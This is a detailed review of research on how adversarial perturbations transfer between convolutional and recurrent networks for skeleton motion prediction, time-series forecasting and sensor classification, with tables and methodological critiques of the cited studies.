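L = L_spatial + 0.1 · L_temporal

The spatial term measures how far the predicted reaction is from the target reaction. Let dₜ be the Euclidean distance between the two skeletons at frame t. The attack succeeds if these distances, added up over all T frames, come to less than a threshold κ. The paper defines the spatial term as the distance from the prediction to a sphere of radius η = κ/T around the target skeleton, which simplifies to

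L_spatial = Σₜ |dₜ − η|

Suppose η is 2. A predicted skeleton at distance 5 from the target adds 3 to the loss, one at distance 2 adds nothing, and one at distance 1 adds 1. The loss is therefore lowest when the output is at the edge of the success region, and it rises if the output moves further in.

The temporal term is there to keep the altered movement looking natural:

L_temporal = Σₜ ( ‖x′ₜ − x′ₜ₋₁‖₂ + ‖x′ₜ − x′ₜ₊₁‖₂ )

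A penalty on jumps between neighbouring frames made the larger changes to the sequence build up gradually. Without it, the body in the altered sequence could lurch within a single frame.

Only the depth coordinate of each joint could change. Depth in the dataset runs from 0 to 7.8125, so the budgets that matter most, 0.225 to 0.45, are about 3% to 6% of the range. The changes may be larger relative to the body, because the range covers the whole scene in front of the camera and a body takes up only part of it.

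The paper is unclear about how the attack computes its steps. It gives the PGD formula with sign steps of 0.03, but also describes the attack as using Adam, a standard optimiser, with a learning rate of 0.001. Both methods largely ignore how steep each slope is, so the earlier point about sign attacks and one-sided transfer applies either way.

### How 82 judges set the threshold

There is no obvious distance at which a predicted movement counts as a handshake. Height, handedness and the direction a person faces all affect the distance. Koren and colleagues therefore showed 82 computer science staff and students the outputs for five of the eight target reactions, each at six budgets in ascending order, and asked them to pick the first one that looked like the target. They set κ to the distance of the most popular choice. The table gives the distances of those outputs, rounded to one decimal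 place.

| Target reaction | ε = 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.45 | Threshold κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handshaking | 90.9 | 84.3 | 79.5 | 74.5 | 45.0 | 35.0 | 79.5 |
| Punching | 52.0 | 47.6 | 44.0 | 41.8 | 39.1 | 34.9 | 52.0 |
| Kicking | 100.6 | 93.2 | 86.6 | 80.7 | 47.5 | 35.4 | 93.2 |
| Departing | 85.0 | 76.8 | 71.8 | 67.6 | 41.8 | 32.7 | 71.8 |
| Pushing | 28.7 | 26.6 | 25.2 | 24.0 | 22.8 | 21.3 | 22.8 |

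Asking people was sensible, but the resulting thresholds are weakly supported. The judges did not always agree, and for three of the reactions the recorded answers add up to fewer than 82. Departing has only 56 answers, 26 of them for the winning output. The paper also doesn't say which of the two networks produced the outputs.

For the other three reactions (approaching, hugging and exchanging objects), the researchers used the average of the five thresholds, about 63.9. The individual values differ by a factor of four, so the average could be much too lenient or too strict. If the researchers had applied the average to pushing or punching, every output in the table would have counted as a success, even at the smallest budget. If they had applied it to kicking, no output with a budget below 0.375 would have counted as a success.

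Of the 82 judges, 58 accepted the output at the smallest budget as a punch. They might have accepted the network's ordinary prediction too, but the paper gives no success rates without an attack.

### Results in both directions

| Sequences made on | Tried on | Budget | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGRU | DeepGRU (white-box) | 0.225 to 0.3 | Almost 100% |
| TCN | TCN (white-box) | 0.375 to 0.45 | Almost 100% |
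| TCN | DeepGRU | 0.375 to 0.45 | Over 80% for almost all target reactions |
| DeepGRU | TCN | Any | About 30% on average |

Koren and colleagues suspect that convolutional layers are more robust than GRUs. They argue that a perturbation has to affect the feature maps (the filter outputs) that pass between the TCN's layers to fool it, and that an attack made on DeepGRU does not account for these. They left testing this idea for future work.

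This explanation of one-sided transfer is incomplete, because the same argument works in reverse. An attack made on the TCN does not use DeepGRU's gates and hidden states, yet it transfers well. There is also little reason to think that convolution is robust in general. In the forecasting experiments in the next section, the convolutional network is the more fragile of the two. In *Physics-constrained Attack against Convolution-based Human Motion Prediction*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked four convolution-based networks that predict a person's future movements. Their smallest perturbation raised the prediction error by 22% to 295%, depending on the model and dataset.

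A simpler reading is that DeepGRU is more fragile. White-box attacks almost always succeed against it with about two thirds of the budget they need against the TCN. Suppose that a perturbation loses a third of its strength when it moves between the networks, in either direction. A sequence made on one network with a budget of 0.45 then affects the other about as much as a white-box attack with a budget of 0.3. That is enough to fool DeepGRU nearly every time, but the TCN needs 0.375 to 0.45. Attacks would therefore transfer better from the TCN to DeepGRU than the reverse, even though gradient alignment is the same in both directions.

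At a budget of 0.45, white-box attacks fool both networks almost every time, so dividing by the white-box rate barely changes the gap in transfer, which remains roughly 0.3 against more than 0.8. Normalised transfer is therefore inconclusive, because a success rate near 100% can't show whether DeepGRU would have failed at a much smaller budget. Comparing how far each attack moved the outputs would be more informative than counting successes.

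The TCN may also be a better source because its gradients are more useful. Bai and colleagues point out that gradients in a TCN travel back through the layers instead of through time, which avoids the vanishing gradients that affect recurrent networks. The constructed example with 100 readings showed that vanishing gradients can make sign attacks highly one-sided. But the network in that example makes one prediction at the end of the series, while DeepGRU here predicts a skeleton at every frame. The input at frame 5 directly affects the output at frame 5, so even the early frames have a usable gradient. Vanishing gradients could still have some effect, since an early movement also influences later outputs, but the effect is probably weaker than in the constructed example.

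### Why the rate on the TCN stays at 30%

Fragility can explain a gap at any one budget, but not why a larger budget brings no improvement. If perturbations made with DeepGRU were just a weaker version of a white-box attack on the TCN, they should succeed more often as they grow.

Transfer between skeleton-based models normally increases with the budget. *Hard No-Box Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-Based Human Action Recognition with Skeleton-Motion-Informed Gradient*, a 2023 paper on attacks without access to labels, includes several comparison attacks, one of which used an ordinary surrogate, js-AGCN. On NTU60, a large set of recorded actions, raising this attack's budget from 0.006 to 0.01 increased the share of changed predictions from 23.2% to 35.2% on one target and from 14.3% to 20.9% on another. The share also rose on the other two targets.

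The loss that Koren and colleagues used is one possible explanation. Suppose that both networks' outputs start at a distance of 100 from the target reaction, the threshold for success is 80, and every 0.01 of perturbation moves DeepGRU's output 1 closer to the target and the TCN's 0.5 closer. With a budget of either 0.2 or 0.45, an attack on DeepGRU that settles at the threshold uses a perturbation of 0.2. The same perturbation moves the TCN's output only to 90, so the attack fails on the TCN. An attack on the TCN needs a perturbation of 0.4 to reach the threshold, which moves DeepGRU's output to 60, well below the threshold. If the attack on DeepGRU had used the full 0.45, it would have moved the TCN's output to 77.5 and succeeded on both networks.

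A loss set at the edge of the threshold, combined with a more sensitive DeepGRU, could therefore produce both the asymmetry and the flat 30%. This would be a sequence version of the problem Demontis and colleagues described in attacks that stop as soon as the source model misclassifies an input.

The distances in the judges' table keep falling as the budget grows, well after they pass the threshold κ. The handshaking output ends at 35.0, less than half of its κ, and the kicking output falls from 93.2 at the threshold to 35.4. These drops suggest that the attack does not settle at the edge, since the distances would then have stayed near κ.

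The table can't rule out the explanation, because the researchers used those same outputs to choose κ. They must have generated them with a different value of η, perhaps zero, which the paper does not give. The attacks in the transfer test came later and may have used the final thresholds. But the white-box results are also hard to reconcile with a loss that stops at the edge. An attack succeeds only if the total distance is strictly below κ, so outputs that hovered around κ would often fail, yet the white-box attacks succeeded almost every time.

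Alternatively, most of the 30% may have nothing to do with transfer. For each target reaction, the researchers tried to turn every test sequence into that reaction, including sequences where it was already the correct one. With eight interactions in similar numbers, those make up about 12.5% of the sequences. Predictions for similar interactions, such as pushing and punching, may also fall within the threshold without an attack, as may predictions for interactions in which the reactor hardly moves. If close to 30% of the TCN's ordinary predictions already count as successes, a completely ineffective attack would produce a flat line at 30%. Running the unaltered test sequences through the TCN and counting the successes would test this.

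If the loss is responsible for the 30% transfer rate from DeepGRU to the TCN, an attack that uses its whole budget should transfer much better. If the TCN shows the same 30% without an attack, sequences made on DeepGRU barely transfer at all, and the asymmetry between the two models is larger than it looks.

The experiment also lacks controls that would separate the effect of architecture from chance. Koren and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so the weak result for DeepGRU could come from one particular set of starting weights. They also did not test sequences made on one DeepGRU against a second DeepGRU. If those sequences failed too, DeepGRU would be a poor source for any target, and the TCN's convolutions would have little to do with the weak result. They did not measure the size or alignment of the two networks' gradients either.

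### Transfer between skeleton classifiers

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between a TCN and a GRU network on skeleton data. Later researchers have mostly attacked classifiers that identify the action a person is performing. Most of these are graph-convolutional networks, which combine each joint's data with that of the joints connected to it.

In an early test, transfer between graph networks looked easy. *Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (Liu, Akhtar and Mian, 2019) generated adversarial sequences on one graph network, ST-GCN, and tried them on three versions of another, 2s-AGCN. The sequences changed between 86% and 93% of the predictions. The paper did not test transfer from 2s-AGCN to ST-GCN.

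*Understanding the Robustness of Skeleton-based Action Recognition under Adversarial Attack* (2021) came closer to a comparison between architectures. It introduced an attack called SMART and included a recurrent classifier, HRNN, which white-box attacks fooled between 99.6% and 100% of the time on three datasets. But the researchers left HRNN out of the transfer tests. For three graph networks they did test every direction, with these success rates:

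| Source | Target: DGNN | Target: 2s-AGCN | Target: AS-GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGNN | – | 90.6% | 7.2% |
| 2s-AGCN | 98.4% | – | 98.1% |
| AS-GCN | 10.9% | 91.2% | – |

Graph networks can differ from each other by more than the TCN and DeepGRU do, so a rate of 30% in one direction and over 80% in another is weak evidence of a difference between convolution and recurrence.

The table is also nearly symmetrical. Adversarial examples rarely transfer between DGNN and AS-GCN, but they transfer in both directions between 2s-AGCN and each of the other two. Gradient alignment, which is also symmetrical, would produce this pattern. The researchers offer a related guess, that the decision boundaries of 2s-AGCN overlap with those of DGNN and AS-GCN. Transfer between the TCN and DeepGRU is lopsided, which suggests a cause that differs between the two directions, such as the target's fragility or how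 far the attack on the source went.

Small changes in the test can also reverse a ranking of targets. In the SMART experiments, only 3.1% of attacks made on 2s-AGCN succeeded against MS-G3D, another graph network, compared with about 98% against the three other targets. *Hard No-Box Adversarial Attack* used the same SMART attack on the same dataset, but its source was js-AGCN, the half of 2s-AGCN that uses only joint positions. MS-G3D was then the easiest of the four targets to fool, at 35.2%. The two tests also used different perturbation limits and success criteria, and MS-G3D went from hardest to easiest because of one of these differences or the change of source.

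More recent papers describe transfer between skeleton models as difficult. *TASAR* (2024) reports that existing white-box attacks transfer poorly and that results depend heavily on the choice of surrogate. Its benchmark covers graph-convolutional networks and transformers but no recurrent networks. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Skeleton-based Action Recognition* (2024) calls better targeted transfer an open problem. A targeted attack that works on an unseen network more than 80% of the time is therefore surprising. Joint positions may be easier to steer than class labels, or the judges' thresholds may have been generous.

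*Bones of Contention* (2025) tested attacks on ten skeleton models, but its attacks query the target, so they are not pure transfer.

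## Forecasting electricity use and share prices

The TCN in the movement experiment was both the better source of attacks and the harder network to fool, so its attacks may have looked strong only because DeepGRU was weak. Forecasting experiments help to test this. *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression* (Mode and Hoque, 2020) compared a convolutional network (CNN), an LSTM and a GRU network. The CNN was the best source of attacks even though it was the easiest network to fool.

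### Three forecasters on two datasets

The first dataset covers one household's electricity use over almost four years. The networks learned from the first three years to predict the household's active power for the next hour, using the previous 14 hours of seven variables such as voltage and current. The second dataset covers five years of Google share prices and trading volumes. The networks predicted the next day's opening price from the previous 60 days. All the networks had three hidden layers, with 60 units per layer in the CNN on both datasets, and 100 on the power data and 30 on the share data in the LSTM and GRU.

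Mode and Hoque attacked each network with FGSM and BIM at a budget of 0.2. The normalised share prices they quote lie between 0 and 1, so the budget is probably about a fifth of the full range, which is large for a change they call imperceptible. In one example, the CNN's electricity forecast rose from 4.51 kW to 5.24 kW under FGSM and to 6.94 kW under BIM.

A forecast doesn't have a correct class, so there is no transfer rate to count. Mode and Hoque instead measured the percentage rise in root mean square error, a kind of average forecast error that gives extra weight to large misses. This percentage depends on how accurate the network was before the attack. An extra 0.1 kW of error is a 20% rise for a network whose error was 0.5 kW, but a 10% rise for one whose error was 1 kW. Normalised transfer avoids this problem because dividing by the white-box damage to the same target cancels the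 target's original error.

White-box BIM raised the CNN's error by 25.9% on the power data, the LSTM's by 22.9% and the GRU's by 21.7%. On the share data, their errors rose by 35.2%, 27.2% and 28.9% respectively. The table gives Mode and Hoque's BIM transfer results, with normalised transfer calculated from these figures.

| Source → target | Power: rise in error | Power: normalised | Shares: rise in error | Shares: normalised |
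|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN → LSTM | 18.7% | 0.82 | 24.1% | 0.89 |
| CNN → GRU | 18.1% | 0.83 | 23.4% | 0.81 |
| LSTM → CNN | 16.9% | 0.65 | 18.6% | 0.53 |
| GRU → CNN | 16.5% | 0.64 | 19.7% | 0.56 |
| LSTM → GRU | 11.2% | 0.52 | 16.4% | 0.57 |
| GRU → LSTM | 11.7% | 0.51 | 16.3% | 0.60 |

The CNN is still the best source after normalising, and by a wider margin. Its attacks do more than 80% of the white-box damage to each recurrent network, whereas attacks from the recurrent networks do between 53% and 65% of the white-box damage to the CNN.

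Adversarial examples do not consistently transfer worse between architectures than within one. On the power data, BIM attacks made on either recurrent network harm the CNN more than they harm the other recurrent network, even after normalising. The raw figures for the share data follow the same order, but normalising reverses it. The reversed gap is only about 0.04, so retraining the networks could easily change it. FGSM also reverses the order on the power data, where its normalised transfer from the recurrent networks is 0.42 and 0.46 to the CNN and 0.54 and 0.68 to each other.

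FGSM is a poor basis for comparison here, though. On the share data, FGSM examples made on the CNN raised the LSTM's error by 16.9%, while white-box FGSM on the LSTM itself raised it by only 12.9%. The GRU shows the same pattern. FGSM's single large step probably overshoots on the recurrent networks. Mode and Hoque also found that larger budgets did little to strengthen FGSM against these networks, while BIM kept getting stronger.

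### Why the CNN might be a better source

The source network's robustness can't explain one-sided transfer in general. The CNN was the better source in both experiments, but it was the more robust network in the movement experiment and the less robust one here. Fragile targets don't explain the CNN's lead here either, because its targets were more robust than it was.

Vanishing gradients fit part of the pattern. Each network makes one forecast from a window of past readings, so the constructed example with 100 readings suggests that sign attacks should transfer poorly from the recurrent networks to the CNN, and that a longer window should widen the gap between the two directions. With 14 readings, average normalised transfer is 0.83 from the CNN and 0.65 to it. With 60 readings, the gap is wider, at 0.85 and 0.54, but the two datasets also differ in many other ways. Vanishing gradients also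 imply that the LSTM and GRU should transfer well to each other, since both would depend on the same recent readings, but they transfer to each other much less well than the CNN transfers to either.

Another possible explanation is that the attacks on the CNN produce larger perturbations. BIM took 200 steps of 0.001, so a reading changes by the maximum of 0.2 only if every step goes in the same direction. If one network's gradients change sign more often, the steps partly cancel and the final perturbation is smaller. Mode and Hoque don't report perturbation sizes, but their FGSM results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. FGSM changes nearly every reading by the maximum, and on the power data its CNN examples still raised the LSTM's error by 10.2%, compared with 6.6% for examples made on the GRU.

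Layer width doesn't explain the lead either, since the CNN had fewer units per layer than the recurrent networks on one dataset and more on the other.

These results could be due to chance, because Mode and Hoque report no repeated training runs. They also give no baseline for random noise, which matters because the perturbation budget is so large. Suppose random noise of the same size raised the LSTM's error on the power data by 10%. The GRU's attack would then have added only 1.7 percentage points to the effect of noise, compared with 8.7 for the CNN's attack and 12.9 for a white-box attack. The CNN would still be a good source, but there would be almost no transfer between the recurrent networks.

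### Air-traffic messages

A later test of transfer between recurrent networks used data from ADS-B, the system through which aircraft broadcast their position, speed and heading without encryption. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks against Deep-Learning-Based Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Models*, attacked networks that detect false messages. Their LSTM and GRU detectors predict the aircraft's data and raise an alarm if the received data are too far from the prediction. Two other detectors, which also use recurrent layers, reconstruct the data instead.

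FGSM examples made on the LSTM reduced the GRU's accuracy by 18.63%, and BIM examples reduced it by 23.54%. The researchers' own attack, which averages gradients over neighbouring time steps and accumulates them across iterations, reduced it by 36.87%. Half of the test data were simulated anomalies, so a detector that flags everything scores 50%. The GRU started at 90.03%, so the strongest attack came close to the largest possible loss.

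Normalised transfer can't be calculated exactly, because the transfer tests used a budget of 0.07 and the reported white-box figures are for 0.05. For BIM, it has a rough upper limit of about 0.71, because white-box BIM worsened the GRU's performance by 32.94 percentage points at the smaller budget and should worsen it at least as much at the larger one. Mode and Hoque's values of 0.52 and 0.57 for LSTM to GRU are consistent with this limit.

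It is less clear that these attacks exploit a shared weakness. In the white-box tests, the loss of accuracy came entirely from false alarms. BIM increased the share of normal data that the GRU flagged from 9.02% to 83.35%, while the share of real anomalies it missed fell from 10.89% to 2.93%. A detector of unusual data might well react the same way to random noise, which Luo and colleagues didn't test. They also used only the LSTM as a source and no convolutional target, so their results can't show whether transfer between the two families is one-sided.

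### Newer attacks and forecasters

Recurrent forecasters can be more fragile than CNNs. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) also used a CNN, a GRU and an LSTM in *Learn from Adversarial Examples*. On German electricity consumption, their smallest BIM attack raised the GRU's error by 31%, the CNN's by 18% and the LSTM's by 14%. On New Zealand temperatures, the LSTM's error rose most, by 68%, compared with about 50% for the other two.

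Xiao and colleagues' main contribution was an attack that needs no gradients from the forecaster. A search method repeatedly queries the source model to find one reading in each window to change, and a small convolutional network learns to imitate its choices. They found that attacks learned from the CNN were less effective on the LSTM and GRU than on the CNN itself. But they show transfer only as heat maps of the error after the attack, and the CNN had the highest error on all four datasets even without an attack. It would therefore look worst on these maps even if the attack did nothing, so the results provide little evidence about the direction of transfer.

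*Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) examines large forecasting models, but its black-box attacker can query the model and see the forecasts, so the attack does not rely purely on transfer.

Su, Bao and Zhang (2026) provide the most useful recent comparison in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*. They tested transfer in every direction between four current designs: SegRNN (recurrent), TimesNet (convolutional), iTransformer (transformer-based) and FreTS (fully connected layers). The data covered electricity transformers (ETT), electricity consumption and road traffic, and each forecast used 96 past readings.

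Su and colleagues also made the attack more realistic. Forecasting windows overlap, so the same reading appears in up to 96 of them. Earlier attacks alter each window separately and may give one reading different values, although a stored record can hold only one. The new attack adds up a reading's gradients over all the windows that contain it, then changes the reading once, by at most 10%.

With this attack, adversarial examples made on SegRNN harmed TimesNet's forecasts more than examples made on TimesNet harmed SegRNN's on all three datasets, the reverse of what Mode and Hoque found. But the raw figures exaggerate the difference. On the traffic data, the examples made on TimesNet reduced SegRNN's forecast error by 2.7%.

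A comparison attack that searches for perturbations by Bayesian optimisation, without using gradients, helps to explain this odd result. SegRNN's error was the same to three decimal places whichever model the researchers ran the search on, and so was TimesNet's. These perturbations evidently contain little information about the source model, so they can serve as a rough substitute for random noise, although they may be smaller than the budget allows. They reduced SegRNN's error on the traffic data by 3.8%. Almost any disturbance seems to help SegRNN on that data, and the attack made on TimesNet helped it less than these perturbations did.

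The table gives damage as the rise in mean squared error. The last column is the transferred damage divided by the white-box damage, after subtracting the effect of the uninformative perturbation from each.

| Data | Source → target | Transferred attack | White-box attack | Uninformative perturbation | Normalised | Normalised after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETT | SegRNN → TimesNet | 7.5% | 13.8% | 0.8% | 0.54 | 0.52 |
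| ETT | TimesNet → SegRNN | 3.6% | 10.6% | 0.1% | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Electricity | SegRNN → TimesNet | 6.9% | 24.2% | −1.0% | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Electricity | TimesNet → SegRNN | 4.2% | 14.8% | 0.3% | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Traffic | SegRNN → TimesNet | 2.4% | 15.5% | 0.4% | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Traffic | TimesNet → SegRNN | −2.7% | 4.0% | −3.8% | −0.68 | 0.14 |

After the correction, only ETT shows a clear asymmetry. Most of the difference on the other two datasets comes from TimesNet being more fragile and from SegRNN's strange response to perturbed traffic data.

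SegRNN is still the stronger source when both models' attacks are tested on the same third model, so that differences in target fragility can't affect the comparison. Its attacks did between 1.8 and 2.5 times as much damage as TimesNet's to both FreTS and iTransformer on all three datasets. On ETT, SegRNN's attack raised iTransformer's error by 10.6%, while TimesNet's raised it by 4.3%. A white-box attack on iTransformer raised its error by only 8.1%, so even this attack isn't a perfect measure.

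Convolutional forecasters are therefore not better sources in general. A model's specific design may matter more than whether it is convolutional or recurrent. SegRNN processes a series in segments rather than one reading at a time, so its gradients pass through fewer recurrent steps and should fade less. TimesNet folds the series into a two-dimensional grid and applies filters like those used on images, which makes it very different from a simple CNN. These explanations are untested, and Su and colleagues report no repeated training runs.

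The choice of attack can matter as much as the choice of source model. When Su and colleagues used FGSM to alter each window of the traffic data separately, TimesNet's error rose by 85.9%, but the other models' errors changed by only −3.0% to 2.0%. Their single-change attack raised TimesNet's error by only 15.5% but transferred slightly better to all three other models. The window-by-window attack probably exploits quirks of TimesNet that partly cancel out when gradients from many windows are summed. (FGSM and ten-step BIM gave identical figures for every model on the traffic data, which is possible if the gradients never changed sign but could also indicate a fault in the test.) Mode and Hoque's attacks also treated each window separately, so their ranking of source models may partly reflect how closely BIM fitted each network's quirks.

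## Classifying sensor signals and other time series

Studies of time-series classification can count successful attacks instead of measuring forecast error. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues used the 85 datasets of the UCR archive, a public collection of labelled series that includes engine noise, electricity readings and spectra of coffee beans. They generated adversarial series on a ResNet and tested them on another convolutional model, the fully convolutional network (FCN). FGSM examples reduced the FCN's accuracy by 38.2% on average, and BIM examples reduced it by 42.8%.

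Neither network is recurrent, so these figures roughly indicate how well attacks transfer within the convolutional family. On the ResNet itself, the same attacks reduced accuracy by 43.2% and 56.89%. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues didn't attack the FCN directly, so normalised transfer can't be calculated. If the FCN is about as fragile as the ResNet, normalised transfer would be 0.88 for FGSM and 0.75 for BIM. Besides being convolutional, both designs come from the same 2017 paper, and both networks were trained on the same series.

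Some datasets were hard to attack even with full access to the ResNet. Three of the six hardest were simulated, including CBF (cylinder, bell and funnel shapes) and synthetic control. Short series were also harder to attack, because an attacker has fewer small changes to add up.

### Limiting the statistics instead of the readings

The main test of transfer between architectures is in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* (Belkhouja and Doppa, 2022). Belkhouja and Doppa object to the usual limit on how much each reading can change, because series from different classes can lie very close together. In a dataset of chlorine concentrations, some series from different classes are no more than 0.3 apart, and the average FGSM perturbation with a budget of 0.3 is about that size. An altered series might then belong to another class, in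 which case a changed prediction would be correct.

Their attack, TSA-STAT, limits the change in a few summary statistics of the series. These are the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square and either skewness (how lopsided the values are) or kurtosis (how extreme the outlying values are). The attack is targeted, and it minimises the sum of two losses:

L_label = max( highest score of any other class − score of the target class, −20 )

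L_stat = Σᵢ |Sᵢ(x′) − Sᵢ(x)|

S₁, S₂ and so on are the statistics. If a series has several channels, such as the three axes of a motion sensor, each term uses the channel with the largest difference.

The first loss keeps falling until the target class leads by 20, far beyond the decision boundary. Belkhouja and Doppa chose this margin because attacks with a small margin transferred less well to other networks. Demontis and colleagues also found that attacks transfer better when they push the source model towards a confident mistake.

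TSA-STAT replaces each reading x in the series with the polynomial a₀ + a₁x + a₂x², using separate coefficients at every time step. If the coefficients at one step are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.05, a reading of 2 becomes 2.1 and a reading of 3 becomes 3.25. Adjusting all three coefficients helps when the same set has to work on many series, but it adds nothing for a single series, because adjusting a₀ alone can turn any reading into any other value.

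The constraints ignore the order of the readings, which is a serious gap. For example, the series 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, 3, 2, 1 have identical values for all five statistics, so turning one into the other adds nothing to L_stat, even though two of the readings change by 3.

### From a CNN to an LSTM and a GRU

Belkhouja and Doppa generated the adversarial series using a small CNN with one convolutional layer, then tested them on an LSTM and a GRU network that they had not queried beforehand. The table gives the share of attacks that produced the chosen class. The last column shows what that share would be if the perturbation only made the target network's predictions random.

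| Dataset | Classes | CNN → LSTM | CNN → GRU | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine concentration (CC) | 3 | 39% | 49% | 33% |
| Synthetic control (SC) | 6 | 80% | 71% | 17% |
| Human activities and postures (HAPT) | 12 | 37% | 43% | 8% |
| Human activities (WD) | 6 | 50% | 41% | 17% |
| Cylinder, bell and funnel (CBF) | 3 | 89% | 87% | 33% |
| CricketX | 12 | 58% | 56% | 8% |
| CricketY | 12 | 58% | 53% | 8% |
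| CricketZ | 12 | 57% | 55% | 8% |
| Character trajectories (ChT) | 20 | 5.7% | 5.5% | 5% |

The averages are 53% for the LSTM and 51% for the GRU, but the results vary widely between datasets. On the chlorine data, the rate for the LSTM is barely above random guessing, so the attack may be causing errors without controlling which wrong answer the network gives. The rates on the three cricket datasets are six or seven times the guessing rate, which is good evidence that a perturbation made on a CNN can push a recurrent network towards a particular wrong answer.

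The highest transfer rates are harder to trust. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found CBF and synthetic control among the hardest datasets to attack, even with full access to the network, yet attacks on them transfer best here. This could be because TSA-STAT does not limit changes to individual readings. In CBF, a bell rises slowly and drops suddenly, while a funnel rises suddenly and falls slowly, so reversing a bell in time produces a funnel with the same statistics. Reversing a rising trend in synthetic control likewise produces a falling one. If TSA-STAT moves a bell far enough towards a funnel, the LSTM may be right to classify it as one.

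Belkhouja and Doppa checked that the altered series stayed close to the originals, using plots that place similar series near each other. But they show these plots only for the two human activity datasets. Asking people to label the altered CBF series would be a better check.

Their stopping rule also allows large changes. The attack accepts a series once the combined loss is below 0.1. Read literally, this rule would allow a series whose statistics have shifted by 5 in total, provided the target class leads by 5. In a trial on the WD data, the statistics settled close to their original values, so this may rarely matter in practice.

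Belkhouja and Doppa also attacked two other CNNs without querying them. On HAPT and WD, they report success rates of at least 70% in most cases, compared with 37% to 50% for the recurrent targets. This is the closest the study comes to a baseline for transfer between CNNs, and it suggests that switching to a recurrent network reduces transfer. The comparison is loose because the cases behind the 70% figure also include white-box attacks and attacks on adversarially trained networks.

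The study can't show whether transfer is one-sided, because it includes no attacks made on the LSTM or GRU. It also gives no white-box results for these two networks, so readers can't tell whether any transfer reflects a strong source or fragile targets. The source may also have had an advantage, because simple models made better surrogates in Demontis and colleagues' tests. Belkhouja and Doppa ran each experiment ten times and found negligible variance, but they don't say whether they retrained the networks each time.

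### Why attacks on pen movements fail

ChT contains recordings of pen movements made while writing single letters. The attack made each recurrent network predict the attacker's chosen letter less than 6% of the time, about as often as random guessing would.

Belkhouja and Doppa report that attacks on this dataset performed poorly in every black-box setting, including those that targeted the two other CNNs, so recurrence doesn't explain the poor transfer. The statistical constraints don't explain it either, because the Carlini-Wagner attack, an older method that searches for a small perturbation by optimisation, also succeeded at most 10% of the time against unseen networks.

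Belkhouja and Doppa point instead to the original network's poor resistance to noise on this dataset. A fragile network should be easier to fool, so this explanation makes more sense for targeted attacks, which must produce a specific wrong letter. If almost any disturbance changes the predicted letter, a transferred perturbation may still cause an error, but the network could predict any of the other 19 letters.

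If this explanation is right, untargeted attacks on ChT should transfer well. Belkhouja and Doppa report that untargeted attacks succeed about 80% of the time on most of the datasets, but they don't say whether ChT is one of them. If untargeted attacks on ChT also fail, the networks probably rely on different patterns in the pen movements, and the cosine between their gradients should be low. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because attacks did well on the cricket data, which has 12 classes.

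### Surrogates that copy the target

In 2020, Karim, Majumdar and Darabi trained a student network to imitate the target, a process called distillation. They used the student to create attacks with an adversarial transformation network, which learns to turn a clean series into an adversarial one.

Distillation makes it easier to transfer adversarial examples between types of model, because training the student requires only the target's outputs, however the target works. But the student is a surrogate trained on the target's responses to queries, so a successful attack isn't evidence that the two types of model share a weakness.

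According to Belkhouja and Doppa, the method also failed on many inputs and worked for only a few target classes. On many datasets it produced few adversarial examples even in a white-box setting. A low success rate on the target model could therefore be due to the method's failure to generate adversarial examples rather than to poor transfer.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) are much more pessimistic about surrogates in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification*. They argue that CNNs, recurrent networks and attention-based networks classify so differently that one surrogate can't imitate them well. Their main evidence comes from UWave, a dataset of eight classes of hand gestures. They trained surrogates on the target's predictions, which should have made the attack easier than pure transfer.

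The table gives the success rates of their targeted attacks and the ratio of surrogate to white-box success, calculated from those rates. The AutoZOOM attack estimates gradients by querying the target.

| Target | Surrogate attack | White-box PGD | Ratio | AutoZOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional recurrent network | 2.3% | 22.7% | 0.10 | 18.2% |
| LSTM | 6.8% | 21.6% | 0.31 | 19.3% |
| Plain CNN | 33.0% | 58.0% | 0.57 | 100.0% |
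| TCN | 5.7% | 47.7% | 0.12 | 56.8% |
| DynamicConv (attention-based) | 6.8% | 58.0% | 0.12 | 67.1% |

The surrogate attack did poorly on four of the five targets, but the results don't separate convolutional targets from recurrent ones. The TCN is convolutional, and the attack fooled it about as rarely as it fooled the LSTM. With only 88 test series, the difference between 5.7% and 6.8% is one series. When each target's surrogate success rate is divided by its white-box rate, the LSTM is the second easiest target. Only the plain CNN stands out, possibly because the surrogate was also a plain CNN, but Ding and colleagues don't state the surrogate's architecture.

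Ding and colleagues' white-box attack was also weak. PGD had full access to the CNN's gradients and succeeded 58% of the time, while AutoZOOM had to estimate those gradients and succeeded every time. If the surrogate attack used the same PGD procedure, it would have succeeded only 58% of the time even with a perfect copy of the CNN. The weak attack may therefore explain some of the failure that they attribute to differences between models.

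The two recurrent networks resisted every method. Ding and colleagues' own method, BlackTreeS, was the most successful, with success rates of 26.1% on the bidirectional network and 27.3% on the LSTM, compared with 100% on the CNN. BlackTreeS queries the target to find which part of the series matters most, divides that part into smaller ones and repeats until it reaches single readings. It then estimates the gradient one reading at a time.

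Ding and colleagues say the non-linear operations in recurrent networks are to blame because they make gradient estimates inaccurate. Their measurements don't support this very well. When they estimated the gradient for all readings together, as the older query attacks do, they identified the 50 most important positions with 76.4% accuracy on the bidirectional network and 75.4% on the CNN. The recurrent networks may just have been more robust on this dataset, as the weak white-box results suggest.

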